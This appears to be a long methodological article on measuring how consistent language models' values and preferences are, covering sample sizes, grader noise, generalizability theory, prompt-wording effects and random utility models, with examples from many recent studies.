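Suppose a tester gets 80 "tell" answers from 100 runs on Monday and 78 from another 100 on Thursday. If the tester pairs the answers in order, Monday's first with Thursday's first and so on, about 33 of the 100 pairs will not match, because the draws are independent. The disposition is still stable, since the rate of "tell" answers barely changed.

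The comparison can also detect changes in the model. Two batches of 100 samples from the same 80–20 distribution will differ by no more than about 11 percentage points 95% of the time. A drop from 80 to 60 would therefore suggest that the provider had changed the model or its settings.

A model's total score can stay nearly the same between runs even if many individual answers change, because random differences cancel out across questions as well as across repeats. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred models, ran each model three times on every benchmark, changing only the seed. Almost 90% of the results varied by less than one point. The most variable benchmark, with a mean standard deviation of 3.1 points, had only 100 questions.

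### How many samples to draw

The number of samples should follow from the precision the claim needs. Rearranging the simple margin of error gives:

n = z²p(1 − p) / ε²

Here ε is the margin the tester will accept. To estimate a probability of about 0.8 to within 5 percentage points, the tester needs 3.84 × 0.16 / 0.0025, or about 246 samples. Halving the margin to 2.5 points would take four times as many.

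The formula requires a guess at p, which the tester is trying to measure. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) recommends estimating p with a pilot run, but a small pilot can give a poor estimate. For a margin of 5 points, the formula gives 289 samples if 15 of 20 pilot answers were "tell", but only 73 if 19 were. The cautious choice is to assume p is 0.5, which gives the highest number, 385. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) used 100 samples per question, which keeps the margin below 10 points whatever p is.

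Some claims need far fewer samples. If 16 of 20 answers are "tell", the 95% Wilson interval is 0.58 to 0.92, which is enough to support "more often than not". Showing that an answer almost never appears takes many more samples. *SafeLLM4SE* (2026) therefore objects to fixed rules such as always running a test 100 times, and asks researchers to weigh precision against cost. It also asks them to report the typical result, its consistency and the uncertainty in both. For the running example, a report might read: "At the provider's default settings, with no system prompt, the model recommended telling the friend in 80 of 100 fresh conversations (95% interval 71–87%) and never refused. Two answers chosen at random agree about 68% of the time."

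### How the measurement goes wrong

A tester who relies on temperature 0 may report perfect consistency for the 80–20 model. Near-perfect agreement on every item, including items the tester wrote to be evenly balanced, is a warning sign. Even at temperature 0, numerical noise can change the wording. In Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a Qwen3 model described the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and produced 80 different texts, the most common appearing 78 times. With software whose numerical results did not depend on batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical.

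The same experiment shows how paraphrases can be mistaken for disagreement. The texts first diverged at the 103rd token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". These answers are compatible, since Queens is part of New York City. Yet a program that compared whole texts would put the most common answer's share below 8%. A large gap between agreement in wording and agreement in meaning indicates this mistake, and reading a few dozen supposedly conflicting pairs will usually confirm it.

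Asking each question only once can misrepresent how the model usually answers it. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) drew 20 answers from Llama 3.1 8B for each of a set of safety prompts. A single answer matched the majority verdict only 92.5% of the time, so a test with one sample per prompt would have misclassified about one prompt in 13. Single samples can still give a good average over many questions, but they can't show whether answers vary within each question or only between questions. Suppose a model answers "tell" to 80% of 1,000 questions, each asked once. It might be split 80–20 on every question, or it might always say "tell" on 800 and always "withhold" on 200. Asking each question twice distinguishes the two cases, because the pairs of answers would agree about 68% of the time in the first and every time in the second.

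Refusals can make a model look perfectly stable. A model that declines to answer in all 100 runs has an agreement of 1 and an entropy of 0, but it has given no advice about candour. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) counted refusals as a third kind of answer when calculating entropy, which prevents a tester from mistaking them for one of the two positions. A high refusal rate can still lower the entropy, so testers have to report the refusal rate next to any measure of consistency.

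Many testers use another language model to grade the answers, and these graders are inconsistent too. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the most reliable grader on a set of chatbot conversations gave the same judgement in all three runs in 61.3% of cases. *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026) had a grader score 312 outputs three times each, and all three scores matched for 68.6% of the outputs. How much this noise matters depends on which models are being compared. *MÖVE* (2026), a German public-sector benchmark, found that the noise was small relative to the full range of models' scores but about as large as the typical gap between neighbours in the ranking.

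If a grader misreads one answer in ten at random, the 80–20 model's answers will be coded "tell" 74% of the time (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1), and agreement will fall from 0.68 to 0.62. A model whose answer is always "tell" will look like a 90–10 model. The tester can detect this by running the grader twice on the same stored answers, since any change in the codes must come from the grader.

Setting the temperature to 0 is easier to justify for the grader than for the model under test, because the grader is only a measuring tool. In *AI-Based Measurement of Innovation*, Nowak, Figge and Häussler (2025) used language models to classify texts and found that a higher temperature made the results less reliable but no more accurate. A grader that gives consistent scores can still be wrong, and *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) makes this distinction when it defines a grader's dependability as "consistency,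 not correctness".

People can code a sample of the answers to reveal such errors and help correct them. Suppose the grader codes 74% of 1,000 answers as "tell". People then code 100 of the same answers and count 81 as "tell", where the grader had counted 75. The tester adds the 6-point difference to 74% and reports 80%, with a wider interval because the correction is an estimate. This is the simplest form of prediction-powered inference. Arawjo recommends the method even when the grader agrees closely with people. For many numerical measures of agreement, uncorrected scores in the simulations were most likely to produce false findings when agreement was "almost perfect".

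Finally, a tester may read an even split in a model's answers as inconsistency when neither answer is clearly better. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), a model's repeated verdicts varied most on scenarios open to several plausible judgements. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, found a similar pattern when they asked two models to pick the better of two arguments and then reversed the arguments' order. The larger model changed its choice in 16.6% of pairs when people had little or no preference, but in only 2.6% when people strongly preferred one argument.

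The test should include clear-cut items as well as balanced ones. If a model splits 50–50 on the balanced items but answers "tell" 99 times in 100 on the clear-cut ones, it appears to respond to the reasons in each case. If it splits 50–50 on both, it shows no tendency towards candour.

### A test with ten repeats per model

*Beyond Value Benchmarks* (Zheng, Ren and colleagues, 2026) used a Q-sort to measure the consistency of whole value profiles. In a Q-sort, people arrange statements by importance into columns of fixed sizes, which forces trade-offs. The study used 140 moral statements and nine columns scored from −4 to +4, with 8 statements in each end column and 28 in the middle. Thirty-five people sorted the statements into the columns themselves. Twelve models each ranked all 140 statements, and software divided each ranking into the same columns. Each model ranked the statements ten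 times at temperature 0 and ten times at 0.7.

Repeat agreement here is the average correlation between the scores from each pair of sorts. It differed enormously between models:

| Model | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview | 1.000 | 0.934 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.997 | 0.982 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.599 | 0.773 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.546 | 0.608 |
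| GPT-5.1 | 0.473 | 0.478 |

The models in the table are all old by now, but their consistency at temperature 0 varied widely. Two repeated themselves exactly, while GPT-5.1's sorts correlated with each other at less than 0.5. DeepSeek-V3 was less consistent at temperature 0 than at 0.7. A ranking of 140 statements is a long output, so a small numerical difference near the beginning can change much of what follows.

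GPT-5.1's single sorts were unreliable, correlating at only 0.473, but their average under that prompt was probably quite stable. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average of ten such sorts should correlate at about 0.90 with the average of another ten.

High agreement doesn't establish validity either. A model that listed the statements in the order it received them would also score 1.000. Zheng and colleagues tested validity by comparing the models' value structures with one derived from the 35 people. Gemini-2.5-Pro was almost perfectly repeatable, but its structure had a correlation of −0.03 with the human one at temperature 0, compared with 0.11 for the much less repeatable GPT-5.1.

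This comparison is weaker evidence against the stable models than it seems. The method derives a model's structure from the differences between its ten sorts, and a model that hardly varies has almost none. The Qwen3-32B sorts were all identical, so the method could not calculate a structure for them. A simpler check that avoids this problem is to compare each model's average profile with the three typical human profiles. The best match for any model at either temperature was only 0.33, so even the perfectly repeatable models ordered the statements quite differently from people. This doesn't settle whether the sorts captured the models' own priorities, because a model could have real values that are unlike human ones.

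De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues have more direct evidence that consistency can improve without better judgement. They trained a small model by rewarding it for good moral arguments. On ambiguous dilemmas, the share of verdicts that changed when the options swapped places fell from 14.3% to 6.6%. But the model's accuracy at identifying the morals of fables fell slightly, from 56.5% to 53.4%, and the rate at which it sided with the person telling the story stayed about the same.

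Repeating a prompt also cannot show how the model would respond to a different one. When Zheng and colleagues paraphrased the instructions for GPT-5.1, its average profiles under the different wordings correlated at only 0.10 at temperature 0 and 0.30 at temperature 0.7. They ran each wording only three times, but averages of three sorts should still have correlated at about 0.73 if wording had made no difference.

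## Separating sampling noise from wording, instrument and context

A change of wording can move a model's answer further than the random draws do, and repeating a single prompt cannot reveal it.

Suppose the unwelcome-truth question has many acceptable wordings, and the model's probability of answering "tell" averages 0.8 across them, with a standard deviation of 0.15. The variance of a tester's estimate of that average is about 0.0225 divided by the number of wordings, plus about 0.14 divided by the total number of answers. With a single wording, the typical error is 15 percentage points whether the tester collects 100 answers or 1,000, because nearly all of it comes from the choice of wording. With five answers to each of 20 wordings, or 100 answers in total, the typical error is 5 points.

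### How generalizability theory works

To plan a test like this, a tester has to know how much variation each source contributes. Psychologists estimate this with generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) explains the theory for researchers who collect scores from language models.

The tester first chooses the object of measurement, which is what the scores should tell apart, in this case the models. The tester then lists the facets, which are the conditions that could have been different without changing the claim, such as the wording, the instrument and the run. Listing the facets takes judgement. For example, Kishore points out that a paraphrase which adds a new criterion to the question is a different instrument, not another wording of the same one.

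In a simple design, every model answers through every instrument several times. The theory treats each score as a sum:

Xₘᵢᵣ = μ + aₘ + bᵢ + cₘᵢ + eₘᵢᵣ

Here μ is the overall average, aₘ is how far model m's average across all instruments lies from μ, and bᵢ is how far instrument i raises or lowers every model's score. The interaction, cₘᵢ, is the effect specific to one model on one instrument, and eₘᵢᵣ is the variation between runs. If a second instrument lowers every model's rate of "tell" by 30 points, that is an instrument effect, and the models stay in the same order. If it lowers one model's rate from 80% to 50% and raises another's from 60% to 70%, the models change places, which requires an interaction.

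Each term has a variance component, the part of the total variation due to that term. To estimate the interaction, an analyst averages the runs for each model on each instrument and measures how much these averages vary after removing the model and instrument effects. Chance alone would make them vary by the run-to-run variance divided by the number of runs, so the analyst subtracts that amount. A similar subtraction gives the estimate for the models. If the amount subtracted is larger than the observed variation, the estimate is negative, and analysts usually set it to zero.

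The generalizability coefficient is the share of variation in observed scores that would recur with fresh samples and fresh instruments:

G = σ²ₘ / (σ²ₘ + σ²ₘᵢ / nᵢ + σ²ₑ / (nᵢ nᵣ))

The test uses nᵢ instruments and nᵣ runs on each. Adding instruments shrinks both error terms, while adding runs shrinks only the last one. With a single facet, the formula reduces to the Spearman–Brown formula applied to the intraclass correlation. The formula omits the instrument effect bᵢ because it shifts every model's score equally. That effect does matter for claims about a level, such as "this model recommends telling at least three times in four", and a stricter measure, the dependability coefficient, includes it as error.

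Kishore illustrates the difference between the facets with simulated data, in which three models grade 120 short texts using four versions of the instructions. Repeated runs of any one model with one version agreed closely, at 0.91 to 0.94, where 1 is perfect. Yet the generalizability coefficient for a single grade was only 0.74, because every repeat shared the quirks of the same model and instructions. Five repeats raised it to 0.78, while four grades from two models with two versions each raised it to 0.88.

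### The same preferences through five instruments

Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, applied the theory to eight real models. The study used five instruments to measure each model's preferences about 15 outcomes relevant to AI welfare, such as shutdown, human oversight and the loss of memory between conversations. Hung repeated each measurement five times at a temperature of 1.

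In one instrument, the model had to choose between two described states, in wording taken from *Utility Engineering* (2025). In another, it had to predict such a choice. In two others, the model could earn points by choosing an option that also carried a penalty, described in numbers or in words. These two measured how severe the penalty had to be before the model gave up the points. In the fifth, the model had to say directly how much of one outcome was worth a given amount of another.

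Hung measured each model's profile, the pattern of its scores across the outcomes. Because the instruments use different units, Hung converted each model's scores to a common scale, separately for each instrument. This removed any overall difference in level between models or between instruments. The main analysis excluded three models with missing scores, leaving five.

| Source of variation | Variance | Share | What it reflects |
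|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.1883 | 17.9% | Preferences that all the models share |
| Model by outcome | 0.0279 | 2.7% | Differences between models that appear on every instrument |
| Instrument by outcome | 0.3124 | 29.7% | Instruments ordering the outcomes differently for all models |
| Model by instrument by outcome | 0.1963 | 18.6% | Differences between models that depend on the instrument |
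| Replicates | 0.3279 | 31.1% | Repeats with nothing changed |

Sampling noise is the largest single share. To find how well one model's distinctive preferences would recur, Hung used the model-by-outcome variance as the signal. With one instrument and one replicate, the coefficient is:

0.0279 / (0.0279 + 0.1963 + 0.3279) = 0.0279 / 0.5521 = 0.051

With five instruments and five replicates on each, the instrument term shrinks to a fifth and the replicate term to a twenty-fifth:

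0.0279 / (0.0279 + 0.0393 + 0.0131) = 0.0279 / 0.0803 = 0.348

The same formula gives the coefficient for other designs:

| Instruments | Replicates on each | Error from instruments | Error from sampling | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1963 | 0.3279 | 0.051 |
| 1 | 100 | 0.1963 | 0.0033 | 0.123 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.0654 | 0.1093 | 0.138 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.0393 | 0.0131 | 0.348 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.0393 | 0.0066 | 0.378 |
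| 10 | 5 | 0.0196 | 0.0066 | 0.516 |

Starting from five instruments and five replicates on each, doubling the replicates raises the coefficient only to 0.378, while doubling the instruments raises it to 0.516, even though both changes produce 50 scores per model and outcome. With a single instrument, the coefficient can never exceed 0.124, however many times the tester repeats the questions, because the instrument error stays at 0.1963. Three instruments with one replicate each give a higher coefficient than that. Hung estimates that a coefficient of 0.80, a common standard for decisions about individual cases, would take about 38 instruments with five replicates each, or 29 with unlimited replicates.

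Hung also compares the two components that distinguish models. Differences that depend on the instrument make up 0.1963 / (0.1963 + 0.0279), or 87.6%, of their sum. A small study will show some apparent instrument effects by chance, so Hung simulated 200 studies of the same size in which every instrument measured the same preferences. In those simulations, this share averaged 27.8% and never exceeded 44.2%, so chance alone can't explain the 87.6%.

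The coefficient depends on how broad a claim about values it is meant to support. If a developer cares only about how models answer one particular questionnaire, the instrument is fixed and a model's peculiarities on it count as signal. With Hung's average components, five replicates then give a coefficient of 0.2242 / (0.2242 + 0.0656), or 0.77. For the claim that the same differences would appear on other instruments, the same data give a coefficient of 0.096. A tester who reports high reliability should therefore state which claim it supports.

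The low coefficients also concern differences between models, but a model can value candour even if every other model values it just as much. Testing whether one model's whole ordering of the outcomes would recur means counting the preferences that all models share as signal, which raises the signal variance to 0.2162, and counting the instrument-by-outcome variance as error. Hung's components then give a coefficient of 0.65 for five instruments and five replicates, compared with 0.21 for one of each. Models' preferences are therefore more stable than one would conclude from the figure of 0.348, although a single instrument is still a poor guide to them.

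### Outcomes that survived and models that did not

Hung also analysed each outcome separately. The preference about human oversight had a coefficient of 0.894, so the models differed from one another in much the same way whichever instrument Hung used. The coefficient was 0.769 for attitudes to criticism and 0.746 for attitudes to the properties of a successor model. Only one other outcome, engaging work, had a coefficient above 0.50.

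Four outcomes had a coefficient of zero: deletion of the model's weights, a reduction in computing power, the freedom to leave a distressing conversation, and memory across conversations. This doesn't mean that the models were indifferent. On weight deletion, the models differed, but their differences changed with the instrument. The variance due to particular pairings of model and instrument was 0.683, the highest for any outcome.

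The coefficient for human oversight is probably somewhat too high, because it is the highest of 15, each based on five models, and the highest of many rough estimates tends to be an overestimate. It also applies to an average over 25 scores, whereas a single score on a single instrument would have a coefficient of only 0.36.

The missing models are a more serious limit. The analysis needed a score in every cell, so Hung dropped Claude Opus 4.8, Llama 3.1 70B and a Hermes model built on Llama. Hermes's answers were often cut off. Claude refused 18.4% of the scored requests, and every exchange rate it gave was exactly zero, which left no profile to analyse on that instrument. Because these gaps are not random, the results may not hold for models that often refuse. Hung could probably have kept Llama, because the reported totals imply that it lacked only five of its 375 scores, and the mixed-effects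 models that Kishore recommends can handle a few gaps.

Some of the five instruments also overlap. Averaged over all models, the profiles from the forced choices and the predicted choices correlated at 0.99, and those from the two cost instruments at 0.86. The forced choices were almost uncorrelated with the numerical cost instrument (0.01) and negatively correlated with the verbal version (−0.29). Hung had to write part of the verbal version, so a wording error could explain the negative correlation, but not the near-zero one. A tester who adds another forced-choice questionnaire will therefore see agreement but won't learn whether a different kind of test would agree too. The estimate of 38 instruments assumes that new instruments would differ about as much as these five do.

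No single model or instrument produced the main result. When Hung left out each in turn, the instrument-dependent share stayed between 78% and 93%.

### How much the wording matters

An instrument is a whole method of asking, but smaller changes can matter too. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, put ten questions from international values surveys to 12 models. They asked each question with ten different seeds, and again with 30 system prompts that varied the tone and the description of the respondent. For each model and question, they calculated a noise-to-signal ratio:

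(standard deviation across seeds + standard deviation across prompts) / standard deviation across models

The ratio exceeded 1 in 49 of 117 usable model-question pairs, or 42%. In those cases, a single answer could not reliably show how a model differed from the others.

Nguyen and Ahmad added the two standard deviations to get a cautious upper limit. Independent sources of noise partly cancel, so the sum overstates their combined effect. If each source has a standard deviation of 0.6 and the signal is 1, adding them gives a noise-to-signal ratio of 1.2, but the combined noise is √(0.36 + 0.36), or about 0.85, which is less than the signal. The 42% figure therefore probably overestimates how often noise exceeds signal.

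The zero variation across seeds reported for Claude Sonnet 4.6 is not evidence that its sampled answers are steady. Nguyen and Ahmad ran the model at deterministic settings, so the variation was zero by design. They did this on the grounds that Anthropic's interface has no seed option, but a tester can draw repeated samples without controlling the seed.

Claude's rating of whether homosexuality is justifiable differed from its original rating under 25 of 29 alternative prompts. Because the settings were deterministic, sampling can't account for these differences. They were mostly modest, with a standard deviation of 1.23 on a scale from 1 to 10, so Claude mostly adjusted its rating rather than reversing its view. Wording can also change how noisy the answers to a question are. When Nguyen and Ahmad replaced a paraphrase about "the role of God" with the survey's own question about God's importance,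 the median ratio for that item fell from 1.45 to 0.95.

*The Unsampled Truth* (Schwager, Hau and colleagues, 2026) removed sampling noise by reading the probability of each answer directly from the model instead of drawing samples. The researchers gave two personality questionnaires to 13 small open models, each answering as five different characters. For every character, they combined five versions each of the character description, the task instructions, the questionnaire item and the answer labels, such as 1 to 5 or A to E. This made 625 prompts per character and item, all intended to mean the same thing.

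The distance between two response distributions here is how far probability would have to move along the five-point answer scale to turn one into the other. If a model always answers 4 with one prompt and always answers 5 with another, the distance is 1. On the Big Five Inventory, a standard personality questionnaire, response distributions for prompts with the same intended meaning differed by 0.5 to 1.05 points on average, depending on the model. Changes to the instructions and answer labels usually had larger effects than paraphrases of the item. For many items, these superficial changes together explained more variation than the choice of character did.

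The models had at most 14 billion parameters, and the results may not carry over to the strongest current ones. The characters also provide weak contrast, because their descriptions cover hobbies and habits that may imply little about many of the items. Some of the rewordings also change the meaning of a description. One character puts off reviewing her finances in the original but faces "financial struggles" in a reworded version. This objection applies less to the answer labels, because replacing 1 to 5 with A to E adds no information about personality. The effect of changing the labels shows that a response distribution can depend heavily on something irrelevant even without sampling noise.

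### Why temperature can matter so little

Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026), in *GYROval*, found that changing the temperature had almost no effect on their measurement of models' values, although sampling noise is the largest component in Hung's data. Their benchmark has 224 short scenarios, each with two legitimate courses of action. Half set religious against secular values, and half set obedience against personal freedom. Each model's score is the share of answers that favour the secular or the freer option.

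They tested 20 models at temperature 0, usually 30 times per scenario, and retested 11 of them, each at its vendor's recommended temperature. None of the 11 models' scores changed significantly on either scale. The order of the models barely changed, with rank correlations of 0.989 on the religious–secular scale and 0.966 on the other. Asking in Russian instead of English changed the order more, with correlations of 0.791 and 0.901.

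The two results are compatible because they measure different things. Hung's 31.1% is the share of variation in single scores that comes from repeating the test. Didenko and colleagues compared averages of about 3,200 answers per model on each scale. Even if every answer came from an 80–20 split, the standard error from sampling would be only 0.4 / √3,200, or 0.7 percentage points. The models' overall scores ranged from 55% to 84%, so this noise could reorder only models that were nearly tied. Averaging also reduces sampling error in Hung's study. With five instruments and five replicates, sampling contributes a third as much error as the instruments do, but with only one of each it contributes more than they do.

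Temperature changes the odds of each answer as well as the noise, so averaging alone doesn't explain why the scores stayed the same. A model that answers "tell" 80% of the time at temperature 1 gives that answer every time at temperature 0. But its answers to other questions may lean the other way, so that the changes offset each other. Suppose a model chooses the freer option with probability 0.8 in half the scenarios and 0.2 in the other half. Its average is 50% at temperature 1. At temperature 0 it always chooses the freer option in the first half and never in the second, so the average is still 50%. A model with odds of 99 to 1 in every scenario would also have nearly the same average at both temperatures.

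In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 45 psychological questionnaires to 50 models at temperature 1. Some items appeared twice. When the whole prompt was identical, a model's two answers matched 70.5% of the time and correlated at 0.55. For 35 other items that appeared in two different questionnaires, the researchers averaged each model's answers, and the two sets of averages correlated at 0.915. The single-answer figures are rough because they come from only three items, but the higher correlation between averages is what averaging should produce.

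A non-significant difference does not prove that there is no difference, and the small changes in rank were larger than repeated runs at one temperature would produce. A stable average also does not help someone who asks a question once, so temperature can matter to a person who follows the advice even when it matters little for ranking models.

As Kishore notes, lowering the temperature makes repeated runs agree but doesn't change the variance between prompts. Didenko and colleagues used only one prompt template, so their rankings could change with another. They also kept the two options in a fixed order. Where they could classify the options, the one that counted towards the score came second 91.5% of the time, so a model that simply preferred the second option would have appeared secular and freedom-loving at every temperature.

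### When a value should depend on context

People who think models have values can reply that a sensible value should produce different behaviour in different situations. A candid friend speaks more freely when someone has asked for the truth, and psychologists treat such patterns, called if-then signatures, as part of personality. If a tester counts every change in behaviour across contexts as error, a model that ignores the situation will get the best score.

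Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2024), in *Stick to your Role!*, drew this distinction in an early study of 21 models. They simulated a short conversation about a joke, a poem, grammar, history or chess, then gave the model a questionnaire about ten basic values. A chat about chess should not change whether someone puts tradition above benevolence. The order of the ten values after one topic correlated with the order after another at 0.84 on average in the most stable model, Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, but at only 0.17 in the basic version of Llama 2 70B.

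The same study treated instructions to play a character as a context that should affect a model's answers. When Mixtral played 60 characters from Tolkien's fiction, the differences between them soon faded. The ranking of the characters on each value correlated at 0.42 between topics after three messages and at about 0.16 after 43. The order of values within each character stayed fairly stable over the same conversations, because the characters drifted towards a similar profile. A test that rewarded only consistency would have missed that the model's answers depended too little on its instructions. These models are long out of date, but the distinction between consistency and appropriate dependence on context still applies.

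Didenko and colleagues found that models' answers also depend on context, which is harder to judge. The 20 models chose the secular or freer option in 79.7% of answers when judging someone else's behaviour, but in 57.3% when acting as an agent. The gap could reflect sensible caution, since people too may accept choices in others that they would hesitate to make on someone's behalf. Part of it may come from the scenarios, which differed between roles. However, every model faced the same scenarios, and some models changed much more than others. Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores varied by about 11 percentage points across four roles and GPT-5's by about 30. Someone who wants to deploy GPT-5 as an agent should therefore not rely on its answers as an adviser to predict how it will act.

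The reply could also apply to some of the instrument effects in Hung's study. A person might choose candour when it loses them no points, but not when it does. The model-by-instrument-by-outcome component allows for random variation between replicates, so it reflects repeatable patterns, some of which may make sense. But a repeatable pattern can also be arbitrary, like a preference for the letter B, and the variance component cannot show whether a model is responding to a reason.

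The reply becomes empty if its defenders can call any change sensible after seeing it. A tester can prevent this by deciding beforehand which changes should affect the answer, and in which direction. In the unwelcome-truth case, a friend's request for honesty should make "tell" more common, while replacing numbered options with lettered ones should make no difference. The test then measures the effect of the request and treats any effect of the labels as error. If the labels move the answer by 15 points and the request does not move it, the claim that the model values candour fails, even if each prompt gives the same percentage every time the tester repeats it.

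## Noise around one ranking, or several rankings

An 80–20 split between candour and kindness cannot show whether a model follows one ranking imperfectly or switches between several, because it involves only one pair of options. A tester needs to compare at least three options, two at a time, and check whether one ranking, followed imperfectly, could produce all the percentages.

### Why people who waver still have preferences

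Someone who chooses tea over coffee on seven mornings in ten prefers tea, in the ordinary sense of the word. Psychologists and economists also call this a preference, because such choices vary in an orderly way. People waver most between options they like about equally. If the same person chooses coffee over juice on seven mornings in ten, they will probably choose tea over juice even more often.

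People sometimes choose in circles, taking tea over coffee, coffee over juice and juice over tea. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) summarises evidence that they do this mostly when the options appeal to them almost equally, and that serious inconsistencies are rare once researchers allow for random error.

### Random utility models

A random utility model gives each option a fixed average worth, called its utility, and adds fresh random noise at every choice. The chooser takes whichever option has the higher total. L. L. Thurstone proposed a version with bell-curve noise in 1927. If option x has average utility μ(x) and noise variance σ²(x), and the noise is independent between options, then:

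P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Here Φ(t) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below t. Let A, B and C stand for candour, kindness and loyalty. Suppose that every option's noise has a variance of 1, as *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) assumes when fitting this formula to language models' choices. The denominator is then √2.

1. If A beats B 70% of the time, the fraction inside Φ must be 0.524, so A's utility is 0.524 × √2, or 0.74, above B's.
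2. If B also beats C 70% of the time, B's utility is 0.74 above C's.
3. A's utility is therefore 1.48 above C's. Dividing by √2 gives 1.05, and Φ(1.05) is 0.85, so A should beat C about 85% of the time.

R. Duncan Luce's rule gives each option a positive strength v, and the probability of choosing an option is its share of the total strength of the available options. With two options, this is the Bradley–Terry model, P(x over y) = v(x) / (v(x) + v(y)). The odds multiply, so if x beats y at 7 to 3 and y beats z at 7 to 3, x beats z at 49 to 9, or about 84% of the time. The two models make nearly the same prediction in this case, although they assume noise of different shapes.

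### A test that can tell them apart

Strong stochastic transitivity requires that if A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then A beats C at a rate at least as high as the larger of those two rates. Noise around one ranking meets this condition if it is independent and equally large for every option, because the gap between A and C is at least as wide as the gap between A and B or between B and C. The example meets the condition because 85% is above 70%.

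Now suppose a model makes no errors but has three rankings, ABC, BCA and CAB, and picks one at random for each question:

| Ranking in use | A or B? | B or C? | A or C? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | A | B | A |
| BCA | B | B | C |
| CAB | A | C | C |

The model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each two thirds of the time. It therefore prefers A to C only a third of the time, but the condition requires at least two thirds. The Marquis de Condorcet described the same pattern in elections in 1785, where majority preferences can form a cycle even when every voter has a consistent ranking.

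A model can pass the test and still have several rankings. For example, a model that uses the ranking ABC 80% of the time and CBA 20% of the time passes, because it prefers A to B, B to C and A to C 80% of the time each. The exact percentages still help distinguish this from noise around one ranking. If a model had one ranking and the same 80% preferences for A over B and B over C, Thurstone's formula with equal noise predicts that it would prefer A to C 95% of the time.

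Failing the test does not prove that there are several rankings either, since the noise may be unequal. Suppose A, B and C have average utilities of 2, 1.5 and 0, and the noise has a standard deviation of 3 for A and 1 for B and C. A beats B 56% of the time and B beats C 86% of the time, but A beats C only 74% of the time. However, Thurstone's formula cannot produce a circle of majorities like Condorcet's, whatever the variances.

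### Why token scores are not utilities

As the Gumbel-max method showed, softmax sampling has the same form as a random utility model. Each token has a fixed score, noise is added to each score, and the token with the highest total is chosen. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, use this equivalence to estimate models' attitudes to financial risk. But the equivalence doesn't imply that every model has preferences about the world, because the scores, or logits, belong to tokens and not to outcomes. A model completing "Once upon a" also ranks its tokens, presumably with "time" first, and that ranking expresses no preference. If a prompt lists telling the friend as option "A", the logit of "A" also reflects any tendency to pick the first option.

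Logits are numbers, so the ranking of tokens within one prompt cannot be circular. As Buchanan and Foster point out, the test is whether choices from separate prompts fit one ranking of outcomes. Their twelve models were close to perfectly transitive when choosing between portfolios described by expected return and risk. Yet moving an option within the menu could change its score, and adding a third portfolio that was worse than both others could change how strongly a model preferred one of the original two. Neither change to the menu would alter fixed utilities for the portfolios.

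When a model answers with a single token, the only random step is drawing that token, so the model can't first pick a ranking at random and then answer from it. "Several rankings" then describes how its answer probabilities on different prompts relate to each other. A model that reasons before answering can adopt different priorities on different runs, because its sampled reasoning differs.

### Whether larger models are more coherent

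Mazeika, Yin and colleagues argued in *Utility Engineering* (February 2025) that value systems emerge as models grow. They asked models which of two outcomes they preferred, using a set of 500 that included receiving a kayak and global poverty falling by 10%. They tested 18 open and five proprietary models, usually with ten samples per prompt at temperature 1, and averaged over both orders of the options. Thurstone's model fitted the choices of more capable models better. The probability that three sampled choices formed a circle, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, fell below 1% in the largest models.

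That probability depends on noise as well as on rankings. With the 70%, 70% and 85% of the earlier example, three single answers form a circle 15% of the time, even though there is only one ranking. Answers chosen by coin toss would do so 25% of the time. So the rate falls partly because larger models choose more decisively. A rate below 1% leaves little room for conflicting rankings of these outcomes, but some of the outcomes differ enormously in importance. For example, a model is unlikely to give mixed answers when comparing receiving $10 with an asteroid devastating the Earth, which are both on the list. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are also old by now.

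Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, challenged the link between coherence and scale. They turned 100 of the same outcomes into ladders of seven versions, from least to most desirable, and had models choose between every version and each of 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times per pair at temperature 0. A coherent model should choose a better version at least as often as a worse one. Without reasoning, 25% of ladder comparisons had no reversal for GPT-5.4-Nano, 54% for GPT-5.4-Mini and 41% for the full GPT-5.4. With reasoning, the shares rose to 58%, 74% and 59%. GPT-5.4-Mini was more coherent than the larger GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning.

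Under this measure, one small dip fails a whole comparison, but a model that gives the same answer at every step passes. This may have helped Claude Opus 4.6, which had the top score of 80% with reasoning even though its average choices barely changed along the ladders. GPT-5.4's reversals are harder to dismiss, because it chose the better version 99% of the time when it directly compared two from the same ladder.

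### Evidence for several orderings

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (September 2026), Chawla, Thompson and Young tested directly whether noise around one ordering could explain models' inconsistencies. They gave seven open-weight models every pair within each of four sets of 50 items. The models judged which joke was funnier, which city was larger, which isotope had the longer half-life, and which person a runaway car should hit. The last set came from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about self-driving cars. They presented each pair in four wordings and both orders, and sampled the models' answers repeatedly.

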